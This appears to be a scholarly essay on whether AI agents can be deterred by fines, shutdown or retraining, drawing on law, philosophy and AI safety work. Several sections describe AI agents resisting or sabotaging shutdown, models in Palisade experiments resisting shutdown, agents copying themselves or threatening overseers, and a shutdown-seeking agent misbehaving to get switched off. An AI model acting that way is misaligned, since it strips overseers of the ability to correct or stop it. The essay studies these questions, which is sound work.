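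There is some evidence that people would hold a robot responsible. The Gradient describes an experiment by Peter Kahn and colleagues in which a robot called Robovie judged a game and wrongly insisted that the players had lost. Afterwards, 65 per cent of the players held it accountable to some degree, whereas nobody held a vending machine accountable. Experimenters were controlling Robovie from out of sight, so the players' judgements depended on how the robot seemed to them. People might therefore get less satisfaction from punishing a machine if they were convinced that it felt nothing.

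A threat can deter without moral meaning, as parking fines do, but moral meaning adds to the deterrent in people. A trader convicted of fraud pays the fine and may also feel ashamed and lose her friends. An agent that cannot feel shame and has no use for friends loses only what counts toward its goal, so a fine large enough to deter the trader may not deter the agent.

### Pain asymbolia

People with pain asymbolia, a rare result of brain damage, say they feel pain but are not bothered by it. Some of them smile or laugh when a doctor pricks them, and they make little effort to pull away. In *Feeling Pain and Being in Pain*, a discussion of the condition, the philosopher Nikola Grahek concluded that ordinary pain has a sensory part and an unpleasant part, and that the sensory part alone does not move people to protect themselves.

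This seems to weaken the argument that a goal is enough for deterrence, because the threat of pain stops working once pain no longer feels bad. A machine that predicts a penalty without feeling bad about it might, like the patient, be able to report the penalty but be indifferent to it.

The philosopher Colin Klein argues instead, in *What Pain Asymbolia Really Shows*, that the patients have lost a general concern for their own bodies and that their pain itself may be normal. This would explain why they also tend to ignore dangers that are not yet causing pain, such as someone moving as if to hit them. If Klein is right, pain motivates people only because they care about their bodies, much as a fine motivates only an agent whose goals include money.

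Neither interpretation settles whether a being could care about something without having any feelings about it. In asymbolia the felt badness and the motivation disappear together, so the condition cannot show whether one could survive without the other. A patient who ignored pinpricks but still avoided fines would not settle the question either, because losing money might still upset him. The condition does show that someone can register a sanction and describe it accurately without being motivated by it, as when a patient correctly says where the needle went in. A language model that correctly states the penalty for spoofing has therefore not yet shown that the penalty motivates it.

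### Vulcans

Chalmers argues in *Sentience and Moral Status* that, contrary to a popular view, a being can matter morally even if it cannot have feelings such as pleasure or suffering. His example is Vulcans, an extreme version of the unemotional species in *Star Trek*. They are conscious but never feel happiness, pain or any other positive or negative emotion. They may still have serious goals, such as advancing science or helping the people around them.

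Suppose a Vulcan astronomer wants to finish a survey of the stars. She could save a month by stealing a colleague's data, but the observatory bans thieves for a year and usually catches them. She works out that stealing would probably delay the survey, so she takes her own measurements. The threat deters her even though she does not dread the ban and would not be miserable if she had to serve it.

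If Vulcans are possible, a being can be motivated without anything feeling bad to it. But the example cannot prove that they are possible, because it stipulates that they have goals. Someone might object that wanting a thing partly consists in being pleased at the thought of getting it, so the astronomer only behaves as if she wanted to finish her survey. That objection may matter for how we ought to treat her, but it makes no difference to deterrence, because if she behaves in every respect as if she wanted to finish the survey, she will leave her colleague's data alone.

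Vulcans are still conscious, however, so the example doesn't show whether a machine that isn't conscious could weigh consequences. Chess programs suggest that it could, at least in a narrow domain, since they compare the results of possible moves and few people think they are conscious.

### Does punishment have to be unpleasant?

One objection to punishing a machine without making it suffer is that punishment is unpleasant by definition, so if nothing can be unpleasant for a machine, it seems that nobody can punish one. In his *Prolegomenon to the Principles of Punishment*, the English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave five conditions for the standard case. Punishment must involve pain or other consequences normally considered unpleasant. It must be for an offence against legal rules and fall on an actual or supposed offender for that offence. Human beings other than the offender must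 administer it intentionally, with the authority of the legal system whose rules the offence broke.

Abbott and Sarch assume that AI has no subjective experience, but they think this objection to punishing it can be answered. Hart's definition of punishment requires only consequences that are *normally* considered unpleasant. Anders Breivik, the Norwegian mass murderer, wanted to go to prison because he thought it would further his political aims, but his imprisonment was still a punishment. They suggest that punishment may depend on whether the treatment sets back the offender's interests, regardless of how the offender feels about it.

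Abbott and Sarch then ask whether an AI has interests. Philippa Foot held that things can be good or bad for a plant, given how its species lives and reproduces. An AI also has functions, so in this thin sense shutting it down might be bad for it. Joel Feinberg denied that plants have interests, because he thought interests are made up of desires and aims, which require at least rudimentary cognition. Abbott and Sarch do not decide between the two views. As a fallback, they suggest that a court could convict an AI without punishing it, and instead sentence people who had accepted responsibility for it.

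These replies help to show that the word "punishment" might apply to a machine, but not that a machine could be deterred. Breivik's sentence met Hart's definition, but the prospect of prison could hardly have discouraged him, because he wanted to go there. Having interests in Foot's sense is not enough for deterrence either, since drought is bad for an oak but no one can influence an oak by threatening it with drought.

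Abbott and Sarch expect punishing an AI to deter its developers, owners and users. They presume that it would not discourage other AIs from the same offence, because designers do not make AIs sensitive to criminal law. Destroying a reflex program, which has no goals, would put the same pressure on its owner, so their argument does not support the claim that having goals is enough for a machine to be deterred.

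Abbott and Sarch still reject punishing AI, because courts would have to find some equivalent of a guilty mind in a machine and legislators would have to make AIs legal persons. They worry that this would encourage people to treat AIs as more human than they are, and that AIs might gradually acquire more rights, as American companies have. They think lawmakers could get much the same benefits by less drastic means, such as new negligence offences, wider civil liability, and a rule that makes a designated "Responsible Person" answerable for each AI.

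Most of these are objections to bringing machines into criminal law. They are much weaker against a regulator that takes money from a trading agent's account without convicting the agent of anything. The simplest answer to the definitional objection is therefore that deterrence need not be punishment, since a sanction can deter without being unpleasant or expressing condemnation.

That answer works for the definition, but it does not show that such sanctions are morally acceptable. Hart himself warned against the "definitional stop". Critics of utilitarianism say it would allow a state to punish innocent people whenever this deterred enough crime. Some of its defenders replied that harming the innocent would not count as "punishment", and Hart objected that this only avoids the question of whether it would be right. Likewise, if frustrating an AI's goals would be wrong, calling it a sanction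 would not make it right.

### The moral cost of frustrating a goal

Threatening a person with pain is morally objectionable even if the threat works, because she may live in fear of it. If it fails and someone carries it out, she suffers. Threatening the goals of a machine without feelings causes it neither fear nor suffering, so if only feelings matter morally, there is no such objection on the machine's behalf. The threat may still harm people who depend on the machine, since a fine on the trading agent, for example, comes out of its user's account.

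Philosophers disagree, however, about whether only feelings matter. The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* lists several views about what gives a being moral standing. Some philosophers require the capacity for good or bad feelings. Chalmers requires only some kind of consciousness. Others think that certain desires or forms of agency could be enough without consciousness. On Chalmers's view, it could be wrong to ban the Vulcan astronomer from her observatory for no good reason, but an unconscious trading agent would have no moral standing. The 2020 blog post *Vulcan Interests and Moral Status* leans towards the view that nothing in a Vulcan's life is good or bad for her in itself. It adds that this lack may be bad for her compared with what she could have had, and that we would have strong reasons to give her feelings if we could.

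The desire-satisfaction theory of welfare, on which a life goes well to the extent that one gets what one wants, is the most awkward view for anyone who wants to threaten an AI's goals. In *AI Wellbeing*, Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argue that some existing AI systems may already have wellbeing, because leading theories of the mind imply that they have the beliefs and desires on which wellbeing depends. (Goldstein also co-wrote *How to Count AIs*, which proposes influencing AIs through their goals.) If that is right, a sanction that frustrates an AI's desires could harm it even if it feels nothing.

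On a simple version of this theory, switching from pain to goal frustration would not reduce the harm to the agent. Suppose that an agent can feel pain and also wants money, and that it would be equally unwilling to suffer an electric shock or pay a certain fine. The two threats deter it equally well. If its welfare depends only on how far it gets what it wants, the shock and the fine also harm it equally, because the strength of its preference to avoid a sanction determines both how well the threat deters it and how much the sanction harms it.

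Two reasons to doubt that the harm to present machines is large concern whose life a desire is about and what utility numbers measure. First, many desire theorists think only desires about one's own life count toward one's welfare. If I wish a stranger well and he later falls ill without my knowing, it seems odd to say my life has gone worse. The trading agent's goal is its user's profit, so a fine may frustrate the goal without making the agent any worse off. Second, the numbers in a utility function do not measure how much anything matters morally. Multiplying them all by ten would change none of the agent's choices, and it could hardly make a fine ten times as harmful. Nobody has a good way to compare the agent's loss of 300 with a person's disappointment.

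Giving machines something closer to pain looks riskier. Hu and Rong suggest that developers might build a feedback channel out of the emotion-like representations that researchers have found in the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They acknowledge that the philosopher Thomas Metzinger has called for a moratorium on this kind of work because it might create beings that suffer. They reply that deploying AI agents that cannot receive consequences shifts the burden to people rather than avoiding suffering. After a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver, while Uber faced no criminal liability and nothing happened to the software. Hu and Rong therefore want high-stakes systems to stay, for now, under the control of accountable humans who can stop them.

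Their reply would justify pain-like signals only if nothing less could influence the machine. If an agent already weighs predicted losses, threatening its goals deters it equally well, with less risk of creating suffering. A pain-like signal might help an agent that doesn't weigh such losses to learn, but developers wouldn't know whether the signal made it suffer.

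## What an AI agent has to lose, and agents that do not mind being shut down

A threat deters an agent only if carrying it out would set back the agent's goal, so whoever makes the threat has to find something the agent stands to lose. A regulator could fine a trading agent, cut its computing power, or withdraw its permission to trade on an exchange. It could also shut the agent down, for a week or permanently. Or it could act on the goal directly, by cancelling the agent's profitable trades or having the agent retrained to pursue something else.

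To threaten to undo an agent's achievements, a regulator must know what the agent was trying to achieve. Threatening to take its money or computing power seems to require less knowledge, because these are useful for almost any goal.

### Why almost any goal needs resources

Steve Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) is a standard source for the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same intermediate goals. A system built to make paperclips might gather resources, improve itself and try to stay switched on, because all three would help it make more paperclips. Writers on AI safety call this instrumental convergence and usually treat it as a danger.

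Arbel and colleagues argue that any agent with a goal needs resources, so whoever controls the resources has some influence over what the agent does. They call this the "resource constraint thesis", and it applies both to an agent that runs a vending machine and to one that looks for new drugs. They count legal permissions as resources too, such as a licence to operate heavy machinery or the right to use a trademark. Computing power matters most, because an agent cannot run without it, and having more lets the agent reason for longer, remember more and run more copies of itself. The thesis only requires that the agent recognise it would fail without these resources.

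The thesis makes it likely that losing resources would set back an agent whose goal nobody knows, but it can't be used to predict by how much. Suppose a research agent has a budget of 1,000 for finding a drug and will need only 600 of it. A fine of 300 would leave it with 700, which would not set back its goal at all. A fine of 500 would leave it 100 short, and the project might fail. A regulator who knows neither the goal nor the budget cannot tell which fines will matter. This problem does not arise for the trading agent, because its goal is money and every unit it loses sets it back.

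### Giving an AI something to lose

Most AI agents own nothing that a court could seize, so a fine has to come out of the user's account. Arbel and colleagues propose AI-run companies, called A-corps, which would give AIs assets of their own to manage and therefore to lose.

When someone sets up an A-corp, at least one AI receives a cryptographic key that lets it spend the company's money, sign contracts and settle lawsuits. That AI can issue more limited credentials to other AIs, such as permission to inspect a home network but not change it, or to make purchases of up to $100. A bank that receives a payment order checks whether the credentials cover the payment and does not need to know which AI sent the order. The law would treat everything done with the company's credentials as the company's own act, so an A-corp could not avoid damages by arguing that a subordinate AI had exceeded its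 instructions.

The AIs in charge would then have reason to delegate carefully. If they gave broad powers to an AI with different goals, it could spend the company's assets on its own projects or break the law at the company's expense. Arbel and colleagues expect the managing AIs to test new subordinates, audit them and restrict their permissions. A threatened fine would influence many subordinates only through this supervision. An AI that wants to finish one small task, and will stop running afterwards, loses nothing when the company pays damages the following year.

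The arrangement also depends on lost assets not being replaced. If a human owner topped up the company's account after every fine, the AI managers could come to expect this, and the fines would no longer set back their goals. The fines would still cost the owner money, so the owner might eventually stop topping up the account, but that would be because the fines deterred the owner rather than the AI managers.

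### Kolt's objection

In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) doubts that the usual penalties would work on AI agents. People who rely on human agents, such as employees and investment advisers, influence them with bonuses, fines, dismissal, the loss of a licence and the threat of disgrace, all of which appeal to the agent's self-interest. Kolt argues that AI agents do not by default value money or personal freedom, so it is unclear how a fine or confinement could deter them. He quotes Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey's remark that robots "will maximize whatever they are programmed to maximize".

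The resource argument partly resolves this, because an agent can have a reason to keep its money without valuing money for its own sake. In one of Kolt's examples, a user gives an agent $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million on a retail platform within a few months. If a regulator fined the agent $40,000 at the start, it would have to multiply its remaining capital by almost seventeen instead of ten. A month's suspension from the platform would leave it less time to reach the target. The threat of either penalty could influence the agent even if it had no wish to own anything.

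Kolt's point is stronger for agents that need very little money, such as one that books restaurant tables. A booking agent might still respond to a threat to block it from the booking site, like the video recommender that would ignore a fine but lose clicks under a ban.

Kolt thinks that trying to solve the problem by designing agents to value money or freedom could backfire. He cites Matthew Oliver's argument that a program that cared about its own resources would have a conflict of interest whenever it worked for someone else. A purchasing agent with its own account might choose the supplier that paid it the largest commission. An agent that valued its freedom would have a reason to resist being shut down, which would weaken one of the main ways of stopping it when it misbehaves.

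An agent that values money only as a means can still have these conflicts. Suppose the user of the retail agent wants the $100,000 back halfway through. If the agent's goal is still to reach $1 million, it would do better if the user could not withdraw the money. If its goal is instead to do whatever the user currently wants, it has no reason to keep the money, and it would return it as readily to a user who had changed her mind as to one who was punishing it.

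Kolt also argues that incentives often address the wrong problem. An AI customer service agent may give a customer false information about a refund because it has never handled such a case. A threat cannot give the agent the competence it lacks, although it might give it a reason to look up the policy before answering. Such mistakes limit how much harm deterrence could prevent, but they do not show that deterrence fails when an agent knowingly breaks a rule.

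### A task that is nearly done

An agent that is no longer running cannot pursue any goal, or as Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Threatening shutdown may therefore seem to avoid Kolt's objection, but on this reasoning the agent values continuing to run only as much as it values what it would still achieve by running.

Suppose the trading agent earns 30 a day from honest trading, and its user plans to retire it in ten days. It can gain 100 by spoofing, with a 0.5 chance that the exchange shuts it down immediately afterwards but lets its user keep the proceeds. With ten days left, a shutdown would lose it 300, so the expected loss is 150 and it trades honestly. With seven days left, the expected loss is 105, which is still just enough to deter it. With six days left, the expected loss is 90, so the agent spoofs because it has less left to lose, even though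 the exchange's threat has not changed.

The threat of shutdown is weakest when the offence itself completes the task. An agent organising a poetry reading might forge a permit for the venue. If the authorities delete the agent after the reading, it loses nothing it cared about. But it has good reason to apply for a real permit if it expects them to find the forgery beforehand and cancel the reading. Threatening to reverse the outcome, where that is possible, can therefore deter an agent that the threat of shutdown would not.

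An agent may never regard its task as finished. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, describe an agent that wants to make at least a thousand paperclips. It makes a million and is 99.999 per cent sure that it has succeeded, but it can always raise that probability a little by counting again or making more. They call this entrenchment. Continuing to operate therefore keeps some value for the agent, but not much. If success is worth 1,000 to it, the remaining doubt is worth 0.01, so it can lose at most 0.01 by being shut down and gain at most 0.01 by offending. An agent that has almost achieved a limited goal is thus hard to threaten, but it also has little to gain by offending. Deterrence depends on whether the threatened loss is larger than the gain, however small both are.

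### Copies and successors

An agent may not mind being shut down if something else will carry on with its goal. Arbel and colleagues explain this with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Anna gets the blame whenever either twin does something wrong. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty. In another version, both twins are satisfied as long as one of them gets what she wants. Anna would then gladly confess to Betty's crimes so that Betty could carry on, and only a threat to punish both would deter either of them.

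AI systems could resemble either pair of twins. A developer can run thousands of instances of the same language model at once. If they all share one goal, ending a single conversation is hardly a loss, since the other instances will keep pursuing it. But if each instance's goal is to complete its own user's task, ending the conversation may stop everything it was working towards.

Arbel and colleagues add that a goal may be "indexical", meaning that it counts as achieved only if the agent itself achieves it. Someone who wants to climb Kilimanjaro isn't satisfied when a friend climbs it. A model trained to be helpful might have the goal that the user gets help, which another copy could achieve, or the goal of giving that help itself. Threatening shutdown would be much more effective against a model with the second goal, even though both models might behave identically until someone threatened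 them.

Arbel and colleagues report that Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights, or parameters, of its models, partly because some models act to avoid shutdown. They point out that such a promise can make an agent more willing to accept shutdown only if what the company preserves shares the agent's goal. If the promise worked, it would also weaken shutdown as a sanction, because the agent would expect to lose less. Replacing a model with a newer one has a similar effect only if the new model will pursue the same goal.

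Some evidence suggests that current models respond to this kind of information. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments in which Palisade Research told models that a computer hosted the only copy of them and that they would never run again if it shut down. Models that had already resisted shutdown then did so more often. Arbel and colleagues infer that at least some models extend "self-interested concern" to their copies. The result fits that reading, but Palisade told the models both that they had no other copies and that shutdown would be permanent, so it is hard to say which made the difference.

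If copies share a goal, a sanction has to reduce what they can achieve together. The A-corp has an advantage here, because a fine on the company takes resources from every AI that depends on it. The fine works less well if the same AIs also control a second company, since they can keep pursuing the goal there with the assets the court did not take.

### Where shutdown falls on the scale of rewards

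In the cases so far, shutdown has been either a loss to the agent or no loss. It can also be a gain, and this may depend on something as minor as the number a designer chooses as the starting point of a scale. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) prove this in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* for a mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent that already knows how its environment works. They also study AIXI, a similar agent that has to learn how its environment works.

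These agents receive a numerical reward at every step and choose the actions with the highest expected total. They also assign a probability to each thing they might observe next, and these probabilities can add up to less than 1. If they add up to 0.9, Martin and colleagues interpret the missing 0.1 as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying, meaning that it will observe nothing more and take no more actions. They show that the agent behaves exactly as if death were a permanent state with a reward of zero at every step.

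Suppose an agent has ten steps left and expects a reward of 1 at each. It gets 10 if it keeps running and 0 if someone shuts it down now, so shutdown is a loss of 10. Now suppose the designer subtracts 2 from every reward. The agent then expects −1 at each step, or −10 in total, while shutdown is still worth 0, so shutdown is now a gain of 10.

| | Reward per step | Total for ten steps | Value of shutdown | Effect of shutdown |
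|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rewards | +1 | +10 | 0 | loss of 10 |
| After subtracting 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |
| After subtracting 2 | −1 | −10 | 0 | gain of 10 |

Subtracting a constant from every reward normally doesn't change what an agent does. If the constant is 2, every ten-step plan loses 20, so the best plan is still the best. Shutdown is an exception because it ends the rewards, leaving nothing to subtract from. Martin and colleagues prove the general result for an agent that knows its environment. If its rewards are never negative and it can get a positive total, it will not take an action that is certain to shut it down at once. If its rewards are all negative, it will take such an action whenever it can.

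The same change can make the threat of shutdown an incentive to offend. Suppose an offence brings an immediate extra reward of 3, followed by a 0.5 chance of shutdown with ten steps left. Under the original rewards, the expected loss from shutdown is 5, so the agent refrains. After the designer subtracts 2 from each reward, the same chance of shutdown is a gain of 5 for the agent. The offence is then worth 8 in total, and the regulator would do better to make no threat.

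A designer can prevent this by explicitly including shutdown in the agent's model and shifting the reward for shutdown along with the others. Ten steps of being shut down would then be worth −20 and ten steps of running −10, so shutdown would again be a loss of 10. A designer who didn't think of this could easily create an agent that scores higher by being shut down. For example, developers sometimes subtract a point for every step to make a system finish quickly. If nothing outweighs the deductions, the system does best by ending the episode as soon as it can.

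Martin and colleagues warn that no real computer could run the agents they study and that practical systems may behave differently. Their result is also harder to apply to language models, because a trained model does not necessarily pursue the reward used to train it. Still, the result shows that an agent can be goal-directed without wanting to keep running.

Martin and colleagues prove that because AIXI can never observe its own death, it becomes more confident that a risk was not real each time it survives one. An AIXI-like agent that offended repeatedly and survived would therefore take a threat of shutdown less and less seriously. But if an action leads to certain death, like jumping off a cliff, and the agent never takes it, the agent learns nothing new about that action and may go on believing that it is fatal. The agent may likewise go on believing a threat of shutdown that always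 deters it, because it never tests the threat.

### Agents designed to be indifferent

Developers may want an agent that does not mind being shut down. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) describes the aim as an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Nate Soares and colleagues posed the problem earlier in *Corrigibility* (2015) and explored a solution called utility indifference.

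As Goldstein and Robinson describe it, the agent has two utility functions. It pursues ordinary goals under the first until someone presses the shutdown button, then switches to the second, under which its goal is to shut down. The designer weights the two functions so that, before anyone presses the button, the agent is always indifferent to whether someone will.

The threat of shutdown cannot deter such an agent. Suppose the trading agent expects to earn 300 from honest trading and could gain another 100 by spoofing, with a 0.5 chance of shutdown. If it had only the ordinary utility function, honest trading would be worth 300. Spoofing would be worth 400 without shutdown and 100 with it, or 250 on average, so the agent would trade honestly. Under utility indifference, the designer raises the value of the shutdown outcome to match that of the outcome without shutdown. Spoofing is then worth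 400 either way, so the agent spoofs. In effect, it makes its decisions as if nobody will ever shut it down.

A fine can still deter this agent if the agent keeps running afterwards. A 0.5 chance of a 300 fine lowers the value of spoofing from 400 to 250, and the agent goes back to honest trading. But if the regulator always shuts down the offenders it fines, the fine occurs only in the outcome that the designer has adjusted, and the adjustment cancels the fine as well. Adding shutdown to the fine would therefore remove the deterrent, even though it looks like a harsher sentence.

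Goldstein and Robinson think it would be much harder to train an agent to weigh its goals this precisely than to train one that simply wants to shut down. They propose building the simpler agent.

### Agents that want to be shut down

Goldstein and Robinson's agent has only one final goal, which is to be shut down. Its designers get useful work out of it by putting obstacles in its way and removing them when it completes tasks. They might lock a shutdown button in a safe that only a skilled hacker could open, and offer the agent access in exchange for its work. If it secretly learned to hack, it would open the safe and switch itself off before using the skill on anything else, so its goal would act as a safeguard against dangerous abilities.

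Threatening to shut down an agent that wants to be shut down gives it a reason to misbehave. Goldstein and Robinson discuss this problem under the heading of manipulation. An agent asked for cute pictures of animals might produce disturbing ones so that they would turn it off, and a more capable agent might hack other people's computers for the same reason. They reply that this would be a safe way to fail, because the developers could shut the agent down and improve the next version. That seems right for disturbing pictures but is less convincing for a serious attack, because the agent has a reason to make the attack bad enough that nobody hesitates to switch it off.

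They also suggest a remedy called a "slow shutdown". The developers would reduce the agent's computing power until it was almost off, leaving it too little to manipulate anyone or speed up the process. The agent would then reach its goal later by misbehaving than by doing its work. This adapts an ordinary sanction to an unusual goal by making the agent wait, whereas most agents would be deterred by losing time.

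Retraining could be a sanction too. Goldstein and Robinson note that the agent might resist attempts to remove its shutdown goal, because without that goal it would be less likely to shut down. A threat to retrain it could therefore deter it, even though a threat to switch it off would encourage it. The agent's behaviour would also depend on what it counts as shutting down. Goldstein and Robinson warn that if it thought it was identical with all its copies, it might try to destroy the whole world to make sure none of them was left running.

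### The conflict between deterrence and safe shutdown

The threat of shutdown can deter an agent only if it prefers that its shutdown button remain unpressed. Thornley proves three theorems that show why this preference is a problem in agents whose beliefs and preferences meet certain conditions. The first theorem shows that an agent with this preference will try to prevent anyone from pressing the button, and that an agent with the opposite preference will try to get it pressed. This holds when the agent can leave the button alone, make a press less likely or make it more likely, and its choice affects nothing else. The second theorem suggests that agents discriminating enough to be useful will often have one preference or the other. The third shows that sufficiently patient agents will give something up now to influence the button later, and that more patient agents will give up more.

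An agent that obeys the law to avoid shutdown gives up what it could have gained by breaking the law. The same motive would lead it to sabotage the shutdown switch if that cost less. In the last example, before the designer made the trading agent indifferent to shutdown, it gave up 100 in spoofing profits because it did not want to risk losing 300. If it could disable the switch for 40, it could spoof without that risk and end up 60 better off than by trading honestly.

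An agent can have a motive to avoid being shut down even if it has done nothing wrong. Suppose it trades honestly, but there is a one in ten chance that its user will switch it off because she has found a better program. Its expected loss is 30, so it has reason to give up as much as 30 to prevent this. Unlike a human prisoner's wish to be free, which causes trouble mainly for the prison, an AI agent's wish to keep running can cause trouble for a user who only wants to replace it.

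Designs that make an agent safe to switch off avoid this by removing the preference, so threatening to switch the agent off would not deter it. Developers who want both safety and deterrence have at least two ways to reduce the conflict between them. One is to build an agent that knows about the switch but cannot interfere with it. Such an agent could be both deterred and safely switched off. Thornley's example of an agent that is easy to shut down is MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind. MuZero could not stop people from shutting it down, but it also does not know that they could, so they could not deter it with the threat. Preventing interference becomes harder to guarantee as agents become more capable. Thornley mentions that an advanced agent might copy itself to new servers, block access to its power source, or make promises and threats to the people in charge.

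The other way is to forbid the agent to touch the switch and rely on the threat for everything else, much as Nerantzi and Sartor's hybrid machine is absolutely forbidden to kill but is deterred from lesser offences by penalties. The prohibition would have to hold even when breaking it would greatly advance the agent's goals. If designers could achieve that, it is unclear why they would not forbid the other offences in the same way. A possible answer is that one switch is easier to describe than everything the law prohibits.

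### Sanctions that still work

If developers give up the threat of shutdown, they can still threaten an agent with losses it would bear while running. Fines, less computing power, a suspended licence and the reversal of its results can all set back the goal of an agent that does not mind being shut down. Retraining is a less promising threat, because developers who want to be able to shut an agent down usually also want to be able to change its goals, and an agent that accepts such changes does not treat them as a loss.

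These other sanctions can upset an agent's indifference between running and being shut down. The agent whose rewards come to exactly zero at every step is indifferent between the two, but a bonus of 0.1 would make it want to continue, and an expected fine of 0.1 would make it want to stop. Thornley explains that indifference always has this weakness, because any improvement to one of two equally good options makes it the better one. He distinguishes indifference from a "preferential gap", in which an agent prefers neither option and a small improvement to one of them need not change that.

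A designer might use such gaps in an agent's preferences to keep fines effective without making the agent care about the off switch. The agent would have preferences between futures in which it runs for the same length of time, but not between a longer future and a shorter one. It would avoid a fine that didn't change how long it ran, because it would prefer the same future without the fine. But it would not sabotage the switch merely to run for longer, and a moderate fine would not make it seek shutdown, as it would with the agent balanced at zero. Whether anyone can train a capable agent to have such preferences is a separate question.

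An agent that wants to avoid a fine also has a reason to resist the people who would impose it. This is less dangerous than resistance to shutdown, as long as the agent does not mind being shut down. If it hides money or disputes the regulator's evidence, its operators can still incapacitate it by turning it off, which works even if it has nothing left to lose. But incapacitation requires somebody to notice the offence in time, whereas a credible fine can stop the agent from planning it.

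## When the chance of being caught is small or the threat is not believed

A fine can deter the trading agent from spoofing only if the agent thinks it is likely enough to have to pay. If spoofing would gain it 100 and the fine is 300, the agent trades honestly when it puts its chance of having to pay at 0.5, but spoofs when it puts the chance at 0.2. To deter the agent at 0.2, the fine would have to exceed 100/0.2, or 500.

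| Agent's estimate of p | Expected cost of a sanction of 300 | Sanction needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 150 | more than 200 |
| 0.2 | 60 | more than 500 |
| 0.1 | 30 | more than 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 3 | more than 10,000 |

On Becker's account, a regulator can make up for a low chance of catching offenders with a high sanction. Catching half of all spoofers and fining them slightly more than 200 deters the agent just as effectively as catching one in a hundred and fining them slightly more than 10,000. The second policy needs far fewer inspectors, and if it works, the regulator has no fines to collect.

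Nerantzi and Sartor report the usual objections to punishing people more harshly when the chance of being caught is small, which are that the punishment no longer reflects how serious the offence was and that enforcement becomes selective. They set these objections aside for machines. However, a user whose account had to cover a fine of 10,000 for an offence that brought in 100 could reasonably complain that the fine was disproportionate.

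### An agent cannot lose more than it has

Making a threat more severe to offset a small chance of being caught stops working once the agent has nothing more to lose. Lawyers call someone "judgment proof" if he cannot pay the full amount a court orders. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows that such a person treats any liability above his assets as a penalty equal to his assets. Someone with $30,000 behaves the same whether an accident would make him liable for $30,000 or $100,000. An electricity company with assets of a hundred million dollars might therefore build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of damage.

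Suppose the trading agent has 300 in its account, and spoofing would raise this to 400. No fine can take more than 400, so the agent's estimate of p has to exceed 100/400, or 0.25. If its estimate is 0.2, it expects to lose at most 80, so it spoofs, and raising the fine from 400 to 10,000 makes no difference. In general, if an agent has assets A and would gain G from an offence, a fine can deter it only if

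p > G / (A + G)

Deterring an offence that brought in 200 would require a p above 0.4. An agent with an empty account could lose only what it gained from the offence, so no fine could deter it. Even if it were certain to be fined, it would end up no worse off than if it had obeyed.

The agent may have more to lose than the money it has now. If it expects to earn 30 a day for the next ten days, and the regulator would shut it down as well as empty its account, it could lose 700 in total. The threat would then deter it if it thought its chance of being sanctioned was above one in seven. Courts do something similar when they imprison offenders who have no money.

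Legal scholars used to treat the offender who escapes and the offender who cannot pay as the same problem. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan propose separating them in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*. The difference matters for deterrence because a larger fine helps only with the first. An agent that has 1,000 to lose and puts p at 0.2 will spoof if the fine is 300 but not if it is 600. An agent that has only 150 to lose will spoof even if it puts p at 0.5, because its expected loss cannot exceed 75 however large the fine.

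A bond can raise the limit on what an agent can lose. Suppose the exchange requires a deposit of 600 before an agent may trade, and returns it at the end of the year unless the agent has spoofed. If the user supplies the 600 and the agent counts it as part of the profit it is pursuing, the agent can now lose 1,000, so a p above 0.1 is enough to deter it. If the deposit comes out of the agent's own 300, the limit stays at 400, but the bond still helps because it keeps the agent from spending or moving the money before the regulator catches it. If the agent's goal does not include the bond, the bond can deter only the user.

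Bonds also exclude agents that would have behaved well. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) makes this point about laws that require people to have a certain amount of money before doing something risky. Such laws may improve decisions about whether to take part and how much care to take, but they may also keep out people with few assets whose participation would be worthwhile. A deposit of 600 might be reasonable for a trading agent but would make little sense for an agent that books restaurant tables.

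Arbel and colleagues' proposal for AI-run A-corps raises the same problem. They favour limited liability, under which owners normally lose no more than their stake in the company. They argue that making owners pay more would not prevent harms that the owners could not have prevented. But the AI managers of an A-corp with little money would then have little to lose. Customers may refuse to deal with such a company, but a pedestrian hit by its delivery vehicle had no such choice. Courts can sometimes make the owners of an underfunded company pay its debts, but this deters the AI managers only if they care about the owners' money.

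Compulsory insurance is another possible remedy. Shavell shows why an agent that cares only about its average profit would not buy liability insurance voluntarily. If someone with $30,000 insures himself against a liability of $100,000, seven-tenths of his premium covers losses he would never have had to bear. Someone who dislikes risk might still buy the insurance. Insurance encourages care if the insurer can observe precautions and charge careless agents more. Otherwise, insured agents have less reason to be careful. Insurance is better suited to accidents than to spoofing, since insurers do not usually want to cover deliberate fraud.

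A regulator can get more deterrence out of limited assets by sanctioning only those who break a rule. Suppose an agent with assets of 150 might cause an accident that costs other people 1,000, and a precaution that costs the agent 20 would reduce the chance from 0.2 to 0.1. If the agent is liable for every accident, the precaution reduces its expected payments by only 15, so it won't take it. Under a negligence rule, the agent is liable only if it didn't take the precaution, so taking it saves the full 30 and is worth the cost. Shavell proves more generally that the negligence rule produces proper care at lower levels of wealth than liability for every accident does. A fine for spoofing has the same advantage as long as honest traders never have to pay it.

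### Certainty and severity

Daniel Nagin, a criminologist, reviewed the evidence on human offenders in *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013). He concluded that the certainty of being caught deters crime more than the severity of the punishment. The evidence is mostly about the chance of arrest, so it supports weaker conclusions about the chance that an arrested person will go to prison. Making long prison sentences even longer seems to add little deterrence.

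This is unsurprising in people. Someone planning a burglary can see a police officer outside the house but may not know whether the usual sentence is three years or five. The extra years would also come at the end of the sentence, so they may hardly matter to him now.

An agent that simply multiplies p by S has neither limitation. A 0.5 chance of losing 300 and a 0.05 chance of losing 3,000 both have an expected loss of 150, so they deter it equally well. If such an agent knows both numbers and has enough to lose, Nagin's finding gives us no reason to expect certainty to matter more than severity.

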